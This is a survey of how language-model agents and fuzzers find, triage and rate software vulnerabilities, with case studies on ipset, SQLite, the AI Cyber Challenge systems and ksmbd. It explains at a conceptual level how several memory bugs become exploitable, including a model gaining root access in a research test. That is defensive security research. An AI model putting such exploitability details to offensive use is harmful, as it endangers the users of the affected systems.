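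*Crash Report Enhancement with Large Language Models* (2025) tested how much such explanations help. With a model's analysis added to the crash reports, the top-ranked location was correct in 40.2% to 43.1% of cases, up from 10.6%. In the larger of the paper's two sets of reports, nearly every enhanced report named a specific method as the location, but only about 35% gave the complete cause, up from 23% of the original reports.

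Other systems give the model evidence beyond the crash report. *From Trace to Line* (Xi, Shao and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that reruns the program with a sanitizer and a debugger, combines the evidence into one text, and proposes a ranked list of suspect lines. It then reads the code around those lines and revises the list. On 50 crashes from real projects, the best version found 54.8% of the faulty lines. The basic version, running GPT-5, found 41.7% overall, with 53.8% for buffer overflows but only 10% for problems in the program's environment, where the crash left little evidence. GPT-5 is more than a year old, so current models would probably do better.

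Kernel crashes are harder to diagnose. *KernelDiag* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) uses three agents, which separately examine the requests that programs made to the kernel, the kernel's log and the crash report. Each agent traces its evidence through the source code and records a graph of causes and effects, and the system then combines the graphs. In one example, Linux crashed while looking up a file on a damaged disk image. The bug was in the function that mounted the image, which should have rejected the damaged data. The crash report did not mention that function, but the log contained a checksum error from when the image was mounted. Across the whole test, KernelDiag ranked the right file first in 66% of cases and the right function first in 33%.

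*FuzzAgent* (2026) checks for false crashes caused by a faulty fuzz target. It recovers the values of the relevant variables at the crash and compares them with the library's usage rules.

Google has begun to use such agents on syzbot's reports. *syzkaller AI agentic framework and MCP server* (Vyukov, 2026) announced agents that analyse KASAN reports and draft patches. Syzbot reports about 1,500 findings a year, but Linux had accepted only nine of the AI-written patches by early August 2026, according to *Automating Kernel Bug Fixes* (Nogikh, 2026).

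### Rating severity

Developers can't fix every crash at once, so they need some idea of which ones are dangerous. Microsoft's !exploitable, an extension for the Windows debugger, applies fixed rules to the program's state at the crash and sorts crashes into four classes: exploitable, probably exploitable, probably not exploitable and unknown. A write to an invalid address generally ranks high, because an attacker who controls the write may be able to overwrite something important. A read from an address near zero ranks low, because the program has usually just followed a null pointer. Some rules also check whether the value from a bad read would determine where the program writes or jumps next, but they cover only the next few instructions.

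Researchers later replaced the hand-written rules with classifiers trained on crashes that people had already labelled. The features included the failing instruction, the type of error and the contents of the processor's registers. A classifier can learn patterns that nobody thought to write down, but its accuracy is limited by its labels, and it is very difficult to show that a crash is *not* exploitable. A more basic problem is that both approaches rely mainly on the state of the program when it stopped, and a program under a sanitizer stops at the first illegal access.

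### The ipset bug of 2024

ipset lets an administrator collect many IP addresses in a named set and write a single firewall rule for all of them. One type of set covers a continuous range of addresses and stores it as a bitmap, with one bit for each address. To add an address, the kernel subtracts the first address in the range from it, which gives a position in the bitmap, and sets the bit there.

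On November 11, 2024, syzbot published the report *KASAN: slab-out-of-bounds Read in bitmap_ip_add (2)* (2024). KASAN had detected an eight-byte read starting immediately after an eight-byte block of memory. The report gave the call stack and the place where ipset had requested the block. An earlier syzbot report, from January 2020, shows the same ipset functions and line numbers, but the call stacks alone aren't enough to determine whether the two crashes had the same cause.

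The cause in 2024 was a range check made too early. A request to ipset can cover a block of neighbouring addresses. The kernel checked that the address in the request was within the set's range, then rounded it down to the start of its block. After rounding, it checked the upper limit again but not the lower one.

For example, suppose a set covers the numbers 10 to 20, and a request asks for the block of eight that contains 10. The number 10 passes the check, but the block starts at 8, which is outside the set. The block's position in the bitmap is then 8 − 10 = −2. The kernel stores positions in a type that can't hold negative numbers, so −2 wraps around to a large positive number, far beyond the end of the bitmap.

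When the kernel adds an address, it first reads the bit to check whether the address is already in the set, then writes the bit. KASAN correctly flagged the read, so syzbot classified the bug as an out-of-bounds read. As Carlini and colleagues point out, the kernel would then have used the same wrong position for the write. The bug therefore let an attacker set or clear individual bits of kernel memory within a limited range, which is much more serious than reading a few bytes.

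The kernel had already gone wrong before the read that KASAN caught. One developer's trial patch, which did not stop the crash, printed each position as the kernel worked through the addresses. The kernel got past position 63 without an alarm, and KASAN stopped it at position 64. Position 63 was already wrong because its address was outside the set. KASAN could not detect that error because the access was still within the eight-byte block, which has room for positions 0 to 63.

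The day after the report, Park (2024) proposed a one-line fix in the patch *netfilter* that added the missing check of the lower limit. Neither Park's explanation nor the description in the public record mentions a write, though the record at INCIBE, *CVE-2024-53141* (2024), now rates the bug's severity as high, at 7.8 out of 10. Red Hat's *CVE-2024-53141* rates an attack as complex because the existing reproducer did not work on the company's Linux systems. That is weak evidence, since a different input might still work. In 2026, Carlini's team gave Claude Mythos Preview a list of known Linux bugs, and the model used this one to gain root access. The attack requires a network-administration privilege that most hardened machines withhold from ordinary users.

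Bugs like the ipset one are not rare. Three years earlier, *SyzScope* (Zou, Li and colleagues, 2021) examined 1,170 syzbot bugs that looked low-risk. Fuzzers stop at the first error because the program is already in a corrupted state, so later errors are little help in finding the cause. SyzScope instead lets the kernel continue. For bugs that developers had already fixed, it also fuzzes variations of the original input. It then uses symbolic execution, which treats memory an attacker might control as unknown values and works out which values would lead to something worse.

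SyzScope found a high-risk effect, such as a write to memory or a jump to an address that an attacker could influence, in 183 of the 1,170 bugs. Of the 287 that syzbot had reported as illegal reads, 137, nearly half, had such an effect. One of these closely resembled the ipset bug, with a bad read from a bitmap followed by a write that set a bit. Zou's team did not claim that all 183 were exploitable. The analysis took up to eight hours of processor time per bug.

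A misleading label can delay a fix. In syzbot's records, developers took an average of 29 days to fix out-of-bounds writes and 89 days to fix out-of-bounds reads. Fixes also reach other systems late when nobody recognises a bug as dangerous. Linux developers fixed CVE-2019-2215, a use-after-free reported by syzbot, within 52 days. The fix then took more than a year to reach Android phones, and Google recognised how serious the bug was only after attackers began exploiting it.

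## Big Sleep and the SQLite bugs

Big Sleep, an AI agent from Google, starts with source code, whereas a triage tool starts with a crash and Google's system for writing fuzz targets started with a list of poorly tested functions. Big Sleep picks a part of the code that may contain a bug, then writes an input to check. In October 2024, it found a memory error in SQLite, a widely used database engine. This was the first case discussed here in which the model chose where to look.

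Big Sleep grew out of Project Naptime, which began in mid-2023 at Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers. The researchers chose the name Naptime because they hoped to nap while it worked.

### Project Naptime

In early 2024, Meta released CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark that includes small programs with memory errors, and concluded that language models did poorly on it. Glazunov and Brand (2024), two of the Project Zero researchers, thought Meta had made the test unrealistically hard. The model received a whole source file and had to reply with an input that would crash the program. It could not write out its reasoning, run the program or revise an input that almost worked.

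Naptime gave the model roughly what a human researcher would use:

- **Code browser:** shows the source of a function or variable and lists the places that refer to it.
- **Python tool:** runs scripts, for exact arithmetic and for building complicated inputs.
- **Debugger:** runs the program, pauses it at chosen lines and shows the values there. The program includes AddressSanitizer, so that memory errors stop it.
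- **Reporter:** lets the agent submit a solution or give up. A separate controller then checks whether the program really crashes.

Each attempt could take up to 16 steps. Glazunov and Brand had hoped a model would consider several hypotheses within one attempt, but this proved very inefficient, so they ran many independent attempts instead and let the controller pick out any that worked.

With Naptime, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo scored a perfect 1.00 on the buffer overflow tests, up from 0.05 in Meta's paper. The gain came partly from the extra attempts. When Glazunov and Brand allowed 20 attempts with Meta's original prompt, the score rose to 0.20, all of it from partial solutions.

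In the second set of tests, the model had to crash more complicated programs. Over 20 attempts, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.76 with Naptime and 0.42 without it. Some of the programs had an unintended shortcut: they crashed on any unexpected character. Without the shortcut, the scores fell to 0.55 and 0.32. On a single attempt, the scores were much closer, at 0.32 and 0.26, so Naptime helped most on these tests when the model could try again.

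The benchmark also left out much of the difficulty of real research. Each test program had a bug, and the model knew how its input would reach the program. Glazunov and Brand pointed out that in a large codebase, much of the work is finding the right place to look and understanding what an attacker can control.

### Variant analysis

By autumn 2024, Naptime had become Big Sleep, a collaboration between Project Zero and Google DeepMind. Its first extensive experiment on real software used variant analysis, the search for new bugs that share the cause of a known one. Programmers often make the same wrong assumption in several places, and a fix may correct only one of them. A researcher works out from the fix which assumption failed, searches for other code that relies on it, and tests whether that code fails too. Claude Opus 4.6 later found a bug in GhostScript this way.

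Google Project Zero chose this method partly because attackers kept exploiting variants of bugs that developers had already patched, so fuzzing was evidently missing those variants. The other reason was that the language models of 2024 did better with a concrete starting point than with an open-ended request to find a vulnerability.

The team chose SQLite because Team Atlanta, a competitor in the US government's AI Cyber Challenge, had recently found a less serious bug in it. They collected recent changes to SQLite's code and removed the trivial ones by hand. The agent received the description of a change and the lines it altered, then searched the current code for related problems.

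This was a loose form of variant analysis. The agent started from a recent change that had not necessarily fixed a vulnerability, so it had to work out what might be wrong.

### A column number of −1

Most SQLite tables store their rows in a file, but a virtual table uses code to produce its rows when a query needs them. One virtual table, generate_series, produces a sequence of numbers from a start, a stop and a step.

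Before SQLite runs a query on a virtual table, it passes the query's conditions to the table's planning function. Each condition has a field called iColumn, which holds the number of the column it applies to, counting from 0. A condition can also apply to the rowid, a row's internal number, which is not an ordinary column. In that case, SQLite sets iColumn to −1. Code that uses iColumn as an array index has to check for this special value, called a sentinel, first.

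The planning function for generate_series, seriesBestIndex, did not handle the sentinel correctly. It stores information about the conditions in a stack array of seven four-byte integers, and it subtracts 1 from a column's number to get its position in the array. The start, stop and step columns, numbered 1, 2 and 3, get positions 0, 1 and 2. The rowid, numbered −1, gets position −2, so the function writes to memory eight bytes before the array begins. This error is called a stack buffer underflow.

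The effect depends on what the compiler has placed there. In Project Zero's tests of a release build, the write corrupted half of a pointer that the function was about to follow, which made the bug probably exploitable.

SQLite's developers had put an assertion just before the write to check the assumption that failed, namely that the position is between 0 and 2. Release builds leave assertions out to run faster, but the agent's build included them. The program therefore stopped at the faulty calculation, which gave the agent a clear oracle.

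### How the agent reached the bug

The successful run used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The agent started from a large change to how SQLite plans queries on virtual tables when several branches of an OR share a condition. From the changed lines, it guessed that SQLite might now handle some conditions incorrectly, and it named two planner functions as the most likely places for the error.

After reading more code, the agent adapted a test that came with the change. The test failed to run because this build of SQLite lacked an extension it needed. The agent inferred this from the error message, searched the source for available virtual tables, and chose generate_series from several candidates. It then wrote a query to exercise one of the suspected planner functions. The query made that function call seriesBestIndex, where the assertion failed.

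The agent had predicted roughly the right kind of mistake, but in the wrong function. Project Zero admits that the agent's hypothesis was vague until the crash, and that the bug was only loosely related to the original change. After the crash, the agent's explanation was much better. It identified the sentinel, wrote a query aimed directly at it, and produced a report that was almost ready to send. It mixed up the numbers of the stop and step columns, but this didn't affect the test.

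People chose SQLite and supplied the starting point, so the search was not fully independent. Still, the model did more here than in Google's work on fuzz targets, where a conventional fuzzer generated every input. It chose which functions to read and which table to use, and it changed its plan when the first test failed. It also seems to have drawn on what it learned about SQLite in training, because in other runs it often used generate_series without looking it up first.

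SQLite's developers fixed the bug on the day they received the report, before any official release contained it. Project Zero believed this was the first public example of an AI agent finding an unknown, exploitable memory error in widely used software.

### Could a fuzzer have found it?

Fuzzers had tested SQLite for years without finding the bug, even though the query that triggers it is short. They missed it partly because OSS-Fuzz's target did not include generate_series, and another target contained an older version of seriesBestIndex without the bug. A suitable set-up for AFL existed, but few people seem to have used it.

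Project Zero then tried to find the bug again with AFL. They followed SQLite's own fuzzing instructions, tested the same command-line program the agent had used, and checked that the sample files contained the words "generate_series" and "rowid". After 150 CPU-hours, AFL had not found the bug. They then made the task easier by adding the necessary keywords to AFL's dictionary, but AFL still seemed able to find the bug quickly only if it started with a sample very close to the crashing query.

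A condition on the start column and a condition on the rowid take largely the same path through seriesBestIndex, and only the value of iColumn differs. A coverage-guided fuzzer is therefore unlikely to keep a query that comes close to triggering the bug.

The experiment is weaker evidence against fuzzing in general. The 150 CPU-hours of fuzzing equal just over six days on a single processor core, far less than the hundreds of thousands of hours that OSS-Fuzz has spent on some projects. AFL is also poorly suited to SQL, as Project Zero conceded, and a fuzzer that generates valid SQL would have been a fairer comparison. Project Zero did not report the agent's computing time or the number of runs that found nothing, so the experiment cannot show which method needed less computing.

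The Big Sleep team called the work highly experimental and thought a fuzzer built for a specific target would probably be at least as effective.

### CVE-2025-6965 and the attack that Google says it stopped

Google described its next well-known SQLite find in much stronger terms. In *A summer of security*, Walker (2025), the company's president of global affairs, announced that Big Sleep had discovered CVE-2025-6965, a critical flaw known only to attackers, and that Google had stopped them before they could use it. Walker believed this was the first time anyone had used an AI agent to "directly foil efforts to exploit a vulnerability in the wild".

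This bug also produces a negative index. It affects aggregate queries, which calculate things like sums and averages. According to Google's technical advisory, quoted in *SQLite* (Coopersmith, 2025), SQLite tracked the columns in such a query with a 32-bit number but then stored it in 16 bits. A signed 16-bit number has a maximum of 32,767, so 32,768 wraps round to −32,768. Later code uses the result as an array index, and reads and writes outside the array. As with the first bug, assertions catch the error only in debug builds.

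A Google spokesperson told the news site The Record (*Google says 'Big Sleep' AI tool found bug hackers planned to use*) that the company's threat intelligence group had found signs of someone preparing a zero-day but could not identify the vulnerability. The group passed "limited indicators" to colleagues, who used Big Sleep to isolate it. Joyce (2025), who led Google's threat intelligence work, adds in *Cloud CISO Perspectives* that a person doing Big Sleep's job would have had to pore over two versions of open-source code. This suggests that the agent compared two versions of SQLite, though Google has not described the search in any detail.

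For the claim to hold, attackers must have been about to use a SQLite zero-day, Big Sleep must have found that same bug, and the fix must have come in time. Outsiders can confirm only that the bug was real and that SQLite's developers fixed it. Google is the only source for the rest. The company would not tell The Record who the attackers were or what the indicators were, and it refused to give technical details to the trade publication SecurityWeek. SecurityWeek's *Google Says AI Agent Thwarted Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability* notes that there seem to be no public reports of anyone exploiting a SQLite flaw in real attacks.

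CIRCL's *CVE-2025-6965 (GCVE-0-2025-6965)* (2025) reproduces the vulnerability's public record, which includes an April 2026 assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA. CISA listed a proof of concept but no active exploitation. One would expect this result whether Google had stopped the attack or no attack had been imminent.

In its part of the record, Google gives the agent a smaller role than Walker does, crediting the discovery to Vlad Stolyarov of its Threat Analysis Group, "with assistance from Google Big Sleep". Google rates the severity at 7.2 out of 10, which is high but not critical. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-6965* also rates it below critical, because an attacker has to be able to run complex SQL queries.

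SQLite's developers are even more sceptical, arguing that most CVEs about their software don't matter to most of its users because an attacker must already be able to run their own SQL or supply a crafted database file. They describe CVE-2025-6965 as a read past the end of an array and do not mention the write described in Google's advisory. The official label in the ipset case also covered only the read, but attackers can't reach the SQLite bug in most applications, whether it allows a write or only a read.

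The developers released the fix on June 28, 2025, more than two weeks before Google's announcement. Even if Google did spoil the attackers' original plan, the June release did not protect every user at once, because products that contain a copy of SQLite also had to update. The public record lists Apple's iOS and macOS as affected in versions before 26, which Apple released that September.

### From single finds to daily reviews

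In August 2025, Google published its first batch of vulnerabilities found by Big Sleep, 20 in all. iTnews' *Google publishes 20 new vulnerabilities found by its Big Sleep AI* lists a multimedia framework, printer filters and the Redis database among the affected software. Google withheld the details because the maintainers had not yet fixed the bugs. According to Storyboard18's *Google's AI bug hunter reports 20 new security flaws* (2025), the agent found and reproduced each bug by itself, and a human expert took part in the final check.

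The agent also searched Chrome, where its finds in 2025 included a V8 bug that later led to a variant. By 2026, it was part of Chrome's routine development. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) reports that Big Sleep and CodeMender check new code changes every 24 hours, and that in May they kept more than 20 vulnerabilities out of the released browser. Chrome's developers fixed 1,072 security bugs in versions 149 and 150, more than in the previous 23 versions combined. Big Sleep accounts for only part of that total, because Chrome's security team also runs separate agents and receives many reports from outside researchers.

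V8's developers had to make changes before the agent could work without human checks. An agent can easily report a "bug" in an experimental feature that no user has switched on. According to a 2026 update from Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, V8 now has testing modes that help separate problems in experimental features from those that affect released versions. The agent can use these modes to validate each finding automatically.

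The newest results compare Big Sleep with Fuzzilli, a fuzzer that Project Zero built specifically for JavaScript engines. It is thus the kind of opponent that the SQLite experiment lacked. Fuzzilli runs continuously on many machines, while Big Sleep reviews V8's new changes once a day and writes a proof of concept for any bug it finds. Groß (2026), in *Fuzzers vs. AI*, counted their reports from April to September 2026:

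| What Groß counted | Big Sleep | Fuzzilli |
|---|---:|---:|
| All bug reports | 441 | 316 |
| Reports classed as vulnerabilities | 95 | 178 |
| Vulnerabilities that led to a fix, without known duplicates | 45 | 37 |

Which tool leads depends on the definition used. Big Sleep's total includes many configuration problems with little effect on security. Fuzzilli's lead in the second row shrinks because many of its reports were duplicates or needed no action. In one case, the automatic triage system opened a report and closed it later the same day, probably because a fix for another report had removed the same bug. The system had not detected the duplicate because the two call stacks differed slightly.

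Groß considers the last row the best measure and calls it roughly a tie. Even a tie is a marked change from 2024, when the Big Sleep team expected a specialised fuzzer to do at least as well as its agent. But the targets and models differ, so the two results do not measure progress on a single task.

The tools also found many different bugs, with only 25% of the reported vulnerabilities overlapping. This probably understates how many bugs both tools could find, since a bug that one reports may be fixed before the other finds it. Separate experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023 put the possible overlap at about 60%. That still leaves a large share that only one method could find, and Groß recommends using both. Chrome's security team still finds fuzzing especially good at exposing bugs that depend on interactions between distant parts of the code.

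Groß did not compare the costs of fuzzing and Big Sleep. Google has done some work to make its fuzzing infrastructure efficient but has not yet done the same for Big Sleep, and it has not tuned either system to find the most bugs per dollar.

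## Fuzzers and language models combined in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) from 2023 to 2025. Most teams built single systems in which language models and fuzzers exchanged inputs, whereas Google runs Big Sleep and Fuzzilli as separate tools that search the same code. The organisers planted most of the bugs, so they could count the ones the systems missed as well as the ones the systems found.

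### Tasks, scoring and results

*ATLANTIS* (2025), Team Atlanta's report on its AIxCC system, explains that DARPA's earlier Cyber Grand Challenge (2014–2016) used simplified programs in an artificial environment. AIxCC used real open-source projects in C and Java, such as the download tool curl and the network analyser Wireshark. In the August 2024 semifinal, the systems found 22 planted bugs and patched 15, according to DARPA (2024). They also found one real bug, in SQLite, which led Google to try Big Sleep on the same program.

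Seven of 42 teams reached the final in August 2025. In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) analysed the code and logs of all seven systems. Several of these researchers had competed in the contest or helped to run it, so their study is well informed but not independent. The systems ran for about 143 hours without human help, and each team could spend up to $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models. Of the 48 scored tasks, 16 required a system to search a whole project and 32 required it to examine a recent change, as if a developer had just submitted new code. The tasks contained 63 planted bugs, 40 in C and 23 in Java. The organisers wrote most of the bugs by hand so that models could not recall them from training.

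An input that triggered a bug earned up to 2 points and a working patch up to 6. Judging a static analysis report correctly earned up to 1 point. Teams could earn up to 7 more by linking the findings that belonged to the same bug, but they lost points for wrong links. Late submissions, except for links, earned as little as half the points. The organisers then multiplied each task's score by 1 − (1 − *r*)⁴, where *r* was the share of accurate submissions. A team with 90% accuracy lost almost nothing, and one with 50% lost only 6%. Theori, a security company, submitted so many wrong patches that even this mild penalty kept it from second place.

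Together, the systems found 54 of the 63 planted bugs (86%) and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They also found 18 real vulnerabilities. Zhang's team later counted 25 real vulnerabilities and found that the systems had patched 12 of them.

DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task. Its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts each successful input, patch, verdict or link as a task, so $152 is not the cost of finding a bug. Total spending was $359,000, or about $6,650 for each planted bug found, though this also paid for patches and for several teams to find the same bugs.

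Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points, against 219.4 for the runner-up, the security company Trail of Bits. Zhang's team attributes most of the gap to reliability. Wireshark's test programs took up about a terabyte of disk space, which probably caused Trail of Bits' and Theori's systems to fail partway through. The last-place system ran out of memory, and after that its only output was more than 1,200 inputs for the same bug.

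### How the systems divided the work

All seven systems ran many fuzzers in parallel, and in six, a language model wrote starting files for them. The model read the fuzz target to learn the expected format, then usually wrote a short Python script to build a valid file. Four systems also used a model to generate new inputs when the fuzzer could not get past a check.

In five systems, agents targeted particular bugs. In most of these, a model picked out suspicious code, often with help from static analysis, and an agent wrote an input to trigger the suspected bug. If the input failed, the system gave it to the fuzzer, which could sometimes turn a near miss into a crash. Three systems also passed information from the fuzzer to the agent, such as which code the fuzzer had reached. A sanitizer or similar check confirmed the bug, whichever part of the system had written the input.

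To estimate what the models added, Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary parallel fuzzing on the same bugs, with 16 processor cores for up to six hours per fuzz target. Over three runs, fuzzing found 30 of the 40 C bugs but only 4 of the 23 Java bugs. The Java programs often needed highly structured inputs, and many of their bugs caused endless loops or exhausted memory, which fuzzers handle badly.

The contest systems found 22 of the 29 bugs that ordinary fuzzing missed. Fifteen of these were in tasks that supplied a recent code change, which gave the model a rough idea of where to look. Others could be triggered only by input in a complicated file format or by a step such as compression, which a model could work out from the source code. Most teams had added little to ordinary fuzzing besides language models, so the models are probably the main reason the systems found these 22 bugs.

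### Gondar and the route to a dangerous call

Java prevents most memory errors, so many serious Java vulnerabilities involve a call to a dangerous function, such as one that runs a system command or opens a file. Such a call is known as a sink. A sink that runs a system command is harmless if the program always supplies the same safe command, but dangerous if an outsider can choose it. Jazzer, a Java fuzzer based on libFuzzer, has sanitizers that check sinks for dangerous values.

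Team Atlanta built Gondar to add agents to Jazzer. *Contextualizing Sink Knowledge for Java Vulnerability Discovery* (Fleischer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of Gondar on 54 vulnerabilities in 22 projects. Jazzer alone, run first on three cores for 12 hours per fuzz target, triggered eight vulnerabilities. It again triggered eight when run on 50 cores for 24 hours, about 33 times as much processor time. The larger run reached three more vulnerable sinks but did not trigger the bugs there.

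Team Atlanta's *More CPUs Won't Find More Bugs* reports that half the fuzz targets reached 95% of their final coverage within 15 minutes. After that, adding processors mostly produced more of the same unsuccessful inputs.

A bug that the contest's organisers planted in Jenkins, a server that automates software builds, is hard for a fuzzer to find. The program runs a command from a web request only if the request contains a certain header whose value has the right hash. A hash function turns text into a fixed-length number, and a small change in the text gives a completely different number, so a fuzzer can't tell when a guess is close. But the program calculates the right hash from a phrase in its source code, so a language model that reads the code can find the phrase.

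Gondar first lists possible sinks with CodeQL, a static analysis tool. It removes test code, calls with fixed arguments and calls that the fuzz target cannot reach. A model then reviews the rest and discards a sink only if there is concrete evidence in the code that the sink is safe. This reduces thousands of candidates to a few hundred and keeps more than 96% of the exploitable ones.

Next, an exploration agent looks for an input that reaches the sink. It receives a chain of function calls from the fuzz target to the sink, reads each function for conditions the input must meet, and writes a script to build the input. Gondar then runs the program on that input in a debugger set to stop at the sink. If the program doesn't reach the sink, Gondar reports how far along the chain it got, and the agent tries again.

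Jazzer often reaches a vulnerable sink without triggering the bug, as happened with 21 sinks in the 50-core test. Gondar therefore has a second agent that starts from an input known to reach the sink and tries to modify it to trigger the bug. Gondar passes all the agent's attempts back to Jazzer for further mutation. In ZooKeeper, software that coordinates groups of servers, the agent built an archive file that almost triggered a bug, and Jazzer made the final change needed to trigger it.

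Gondar triggered 41 of the 54 vulnerabilities with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at a cost of $3,051, compared with $3,264 for the 50-core Jazzer test. With GLM-5, a much cheaper open model, it triggered 35 for $392.

The benchmark made the search easier than usual. Only 19 of the vulnerabilities were known CVEs, while 20 came from the contest and the researchers planted the other 15. Every project had a fuzz target that could reach a vulnerability, and the user told Gondar which type to look for. The results therefore show that Gondar is good at reaching and triggering bugs from a suitable starting point, but not how often it would find one in an arbitrary Java program. It did find three previously unknown vulnerabilities during the contest.

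### FuzzingBrain V2 and suspicious points

Sheng and colleagues built FuzzingBrain V2 after their first system finished fourth. The new system organises its search around suspicious points, each of which describes one possible bug in one part of a function. One example, for the image library libpng, describes a branch where the function copies a row of pixels without checking that the destination is large enough. The description identifies the branch in words because models often output made-up line numbers.

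This unit is a compromise between a whole function, where a model may find one problem and miss another, and a single line, which gives it too little context. Separate entries also let the system investigate many possible bugs at once.

One agent flags suspicious points liberally, and another rejects a point only if it is certain the bug cannot occur. This is because a failed test does little harm, but a wrongly rejected bug may never turn up again. For each remaining point, an agent writes inputs while a fuzzer mutates the ones that fail. A separate fuzzer searches the whole program in the background, using some starting files based on rejected points. In the test on the contest's C bugs, the second agent kept 96 of about 1,030 points. These included 35 of the 36 bugs the system eventually found, and the starting files led to the other.

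After 15 failed attempts, the agent can also see which functions its inputs reached. This helped with a planted bug in leap-second handling. An array had 60 entries, for seconds 0 to 59, but a leap second is numbered 60. The program's date check rejected most leap seconds before they reached the array. Once the agent saw that its inputs never got that far, it tried historical leap seconds until one passed the check.

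FuzzingBrain V2 found 36 of the 40 C bugs, compared with 29 for Team Atlanta in the contest. It also found 9 of 12 bugs that Sheng's team classed as hard, against Team Atlanta's 5. One of the nine required the agent to work out a program's encryption from its source code, and no system had found it during the contest. The whole test cost $1,786, or about $50 per bug found.

The comparison favours FuzzingBrain V2 because it used newer models and did not have to run dozens of tasks at once. Sheng's team also gave it the right fuzz target and sanitizer for each bug. Otherwise, it might need a separate search for every combination, or up to 141 searches for Wireshark's 47 fuzz targets and three sanitizers. Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, found 26 of the bugs with the same information and up to two hours of human guidance per task.

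In the test by Zhang's team, ordinary fuzzing had found 30 of the same 40 bugs, so finding 36 is a fairly small improvement. The hard bugs are better evidence of what the agents added, although Sheng's team labeled them hard only after the contest.

### What planted bugs can show

Planting bugs lets the organisers measure how many a system misses, but the result depends on which bugs they plant. They made most of the C bugs in Wireshark and two other projects easy to find so they could test patching there. They also excluded from scoring five tasks that had no fuzz targets. Each planted bug had to cause a failure that the contest's software could detect, which ruled out many logic bugs. Some planted bugs, like the Jenkins backdoor, resemble puzzles more than ordinary programming mistakes. A system that finds 86% of such bugs may find a much smaller share of the real ones in a project.

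Bugs found in real software are better evidence that a system is useful, though nobody knows how many it missed. After the final, DARPA offered $1.4 million for finding and fixing vulnerabilities in important software. By March 2026, the teams had found 83, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

FuzzingBrain V2 found 41 new bugs in 19 projects, with a budget of about $200 per project. Developers had confirmed 26 and fixed 23 when Sheng's team wrote the paper. The paper's abstract gives a smaller count of 29 bugs in 12 projects. The most common type was a null pointer dereference, which often only crashes the program.

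The system also found a heap overflow in a mature library for converting Unicode text. The existing fuzz target called the standard conversion function, which always reserves enough memory for the output. A supposedly safe version lets the caller choose the output size, and the agents suspected it might handle small sizes badly. The system wrote a new fuzz target for this version and confirmed the bug within 12 minutes. The function wrote its output before checking whether there was room.

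### How much the fuzzer contributes

In an ablation, researchers remove one part of a system and measure how the results change. Sheng's team did this for five parts of FuzzingBrain V2. The times are averages per bug found.

| Version of FuzzingBrain V2 | Bugs found, of 40 | Minutes, recent change | Minutes, whole project |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Full system | 36 | 12 | 18 |
| No tools for observing the running program | 28 | 25 | 27 |
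| No check of suspicious points | 30 | 38 | Most timed out |
| No division of the code by feature | 29 | 12 | 48 |
| No background fuzzer | 35 | 24 | 31 |
| No fuzzer for suspicious points | 19 | 2 | 2 |

The background fuzzer was the first to trigger 21 of the 36 bugs, some of them within seconds. It mainly saved time. Without it, the system found only one fewer bug, so the agents could have found nearly all of the 21 more slowly.

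The last row is harder to interpret because the fuzzer for suspicious points also runs the inputs that the model writes, so removing it also removes much of the model's contribution. Without this fuzzer, the system found none of the hard bugs. Without the tools for observing the running program, it found only one of them, although the model could still read all the code. To find the hard bugs, the model therefore needed to see what its inputs did as well as read the code. Smaller differences in the table may be due to chance, since the version that did not check suspicious points found one bug that the full system missed.

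The fuzzer's contribution is easier to see for Java. Fleischer and colleagues found that seven of the 54 vulnerabilities required both Jazzer and the agents. In a version of Gondar that triggered 37 vulnerabilities, removing the second agent cut the total to 18. Removing the exploration agent reduced the number of vulnerable sinks reached from 42 to 29.

Adding a model to a fuzzer does not always help. Shellphish, a university team in the final, used models to add notes to the source code marking which program states the fuzzer should count as progress. *AIJon* (2026) tested a similar method on a standard set of bugs. With the notes, the fuzzer triggered 16 bugs sooner and 18 later, partly because the notes did not always lead it towards the bug.

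### Agents that use conventional tools

*OverrideFuzz* (2026) predicts that fuzzing will move into a supporting role as models get better at reading large programs. The fuzzer would still try many similar inputs, because it can do so with far fewer resources than a model. In *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough*, Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues (2026) go further in arguing for agents, which they used on operating systems, drivers, device software and web applications.

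Their work still depends heavily on conventional tools. In Linux, they found about 200 different crashes by combining agents with fuzzing and KASAN. One came from a bug in a feature that lets the kernel treat several network cards as one. To send a message through every card, the kernel gave the original to the last card and copies to the others. If someone added a card at the wrong moment, two cards could each count as the last, and the kernel would use the original after freeing it. The bug survived four years of continuous fuzzing because a coverage-guided fuzzer got no useful feedback until the timing was exactly right. An agent identified the related functions and directed the fuzzer to focus on them, which eventually exposed the bug.

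The paper makes a good case for adding agents, but it has no controlled comparison with conventional tools. Most of the bugs the agents proposed in Windows drivers were false, so the team used symbolic execution to rule out many of them before a person looked at the rest.

Web applications were harder to check. Agents reported more than 200 vulnerabilities in about 25 applications and supplied a proof of concept for each, but many were false alarms. Some of the proofs of concept worked only in a test environment. In one case, an agent reported that one user might see another's data, but the application's rules allowed both users to see it.

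## Reasoning about allocated and freed memory in the Linux file server

The systems in the AI Cyber Challenge had to make a program fail to prove that it had a bug. *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, by the security researcher Sean Heelan, describes how OpenAI's o3 model found a serious bug in the Linux kernel in May 2025 by reading about 12,000 lines of source code, without running anything. The bug is a use-after-free that occurs only when two network connections act at nearly the same time.

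The bug was in ksmbd, a file server that runs inside the kernel and uses SMB, the Windows file-sharing protocol. Anyone who can reach the machine over the network may be able to send data straight to the kernel. According to Doyensec's *ksmbd vulnerability research* (2025), Linux stopped labelling ksmbd as experimental in version 6.6 but does not enable it by default. To serve many clients at once, ksmbd gives their requests to worker threads, which run in parallel and share data.

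### Who owns an object and who may free it

To find a use-after-free by reading code, a reviewer has to answer four questions about an object in memory:

- Which part of the program owns the object, meaning that it is responsible for freeing it?
- Which paths through the code free it, including the paths that handle errors?
- What else still holds a pointer to it at that moment?
- Can another thread use such a pointer while the object is being freed?

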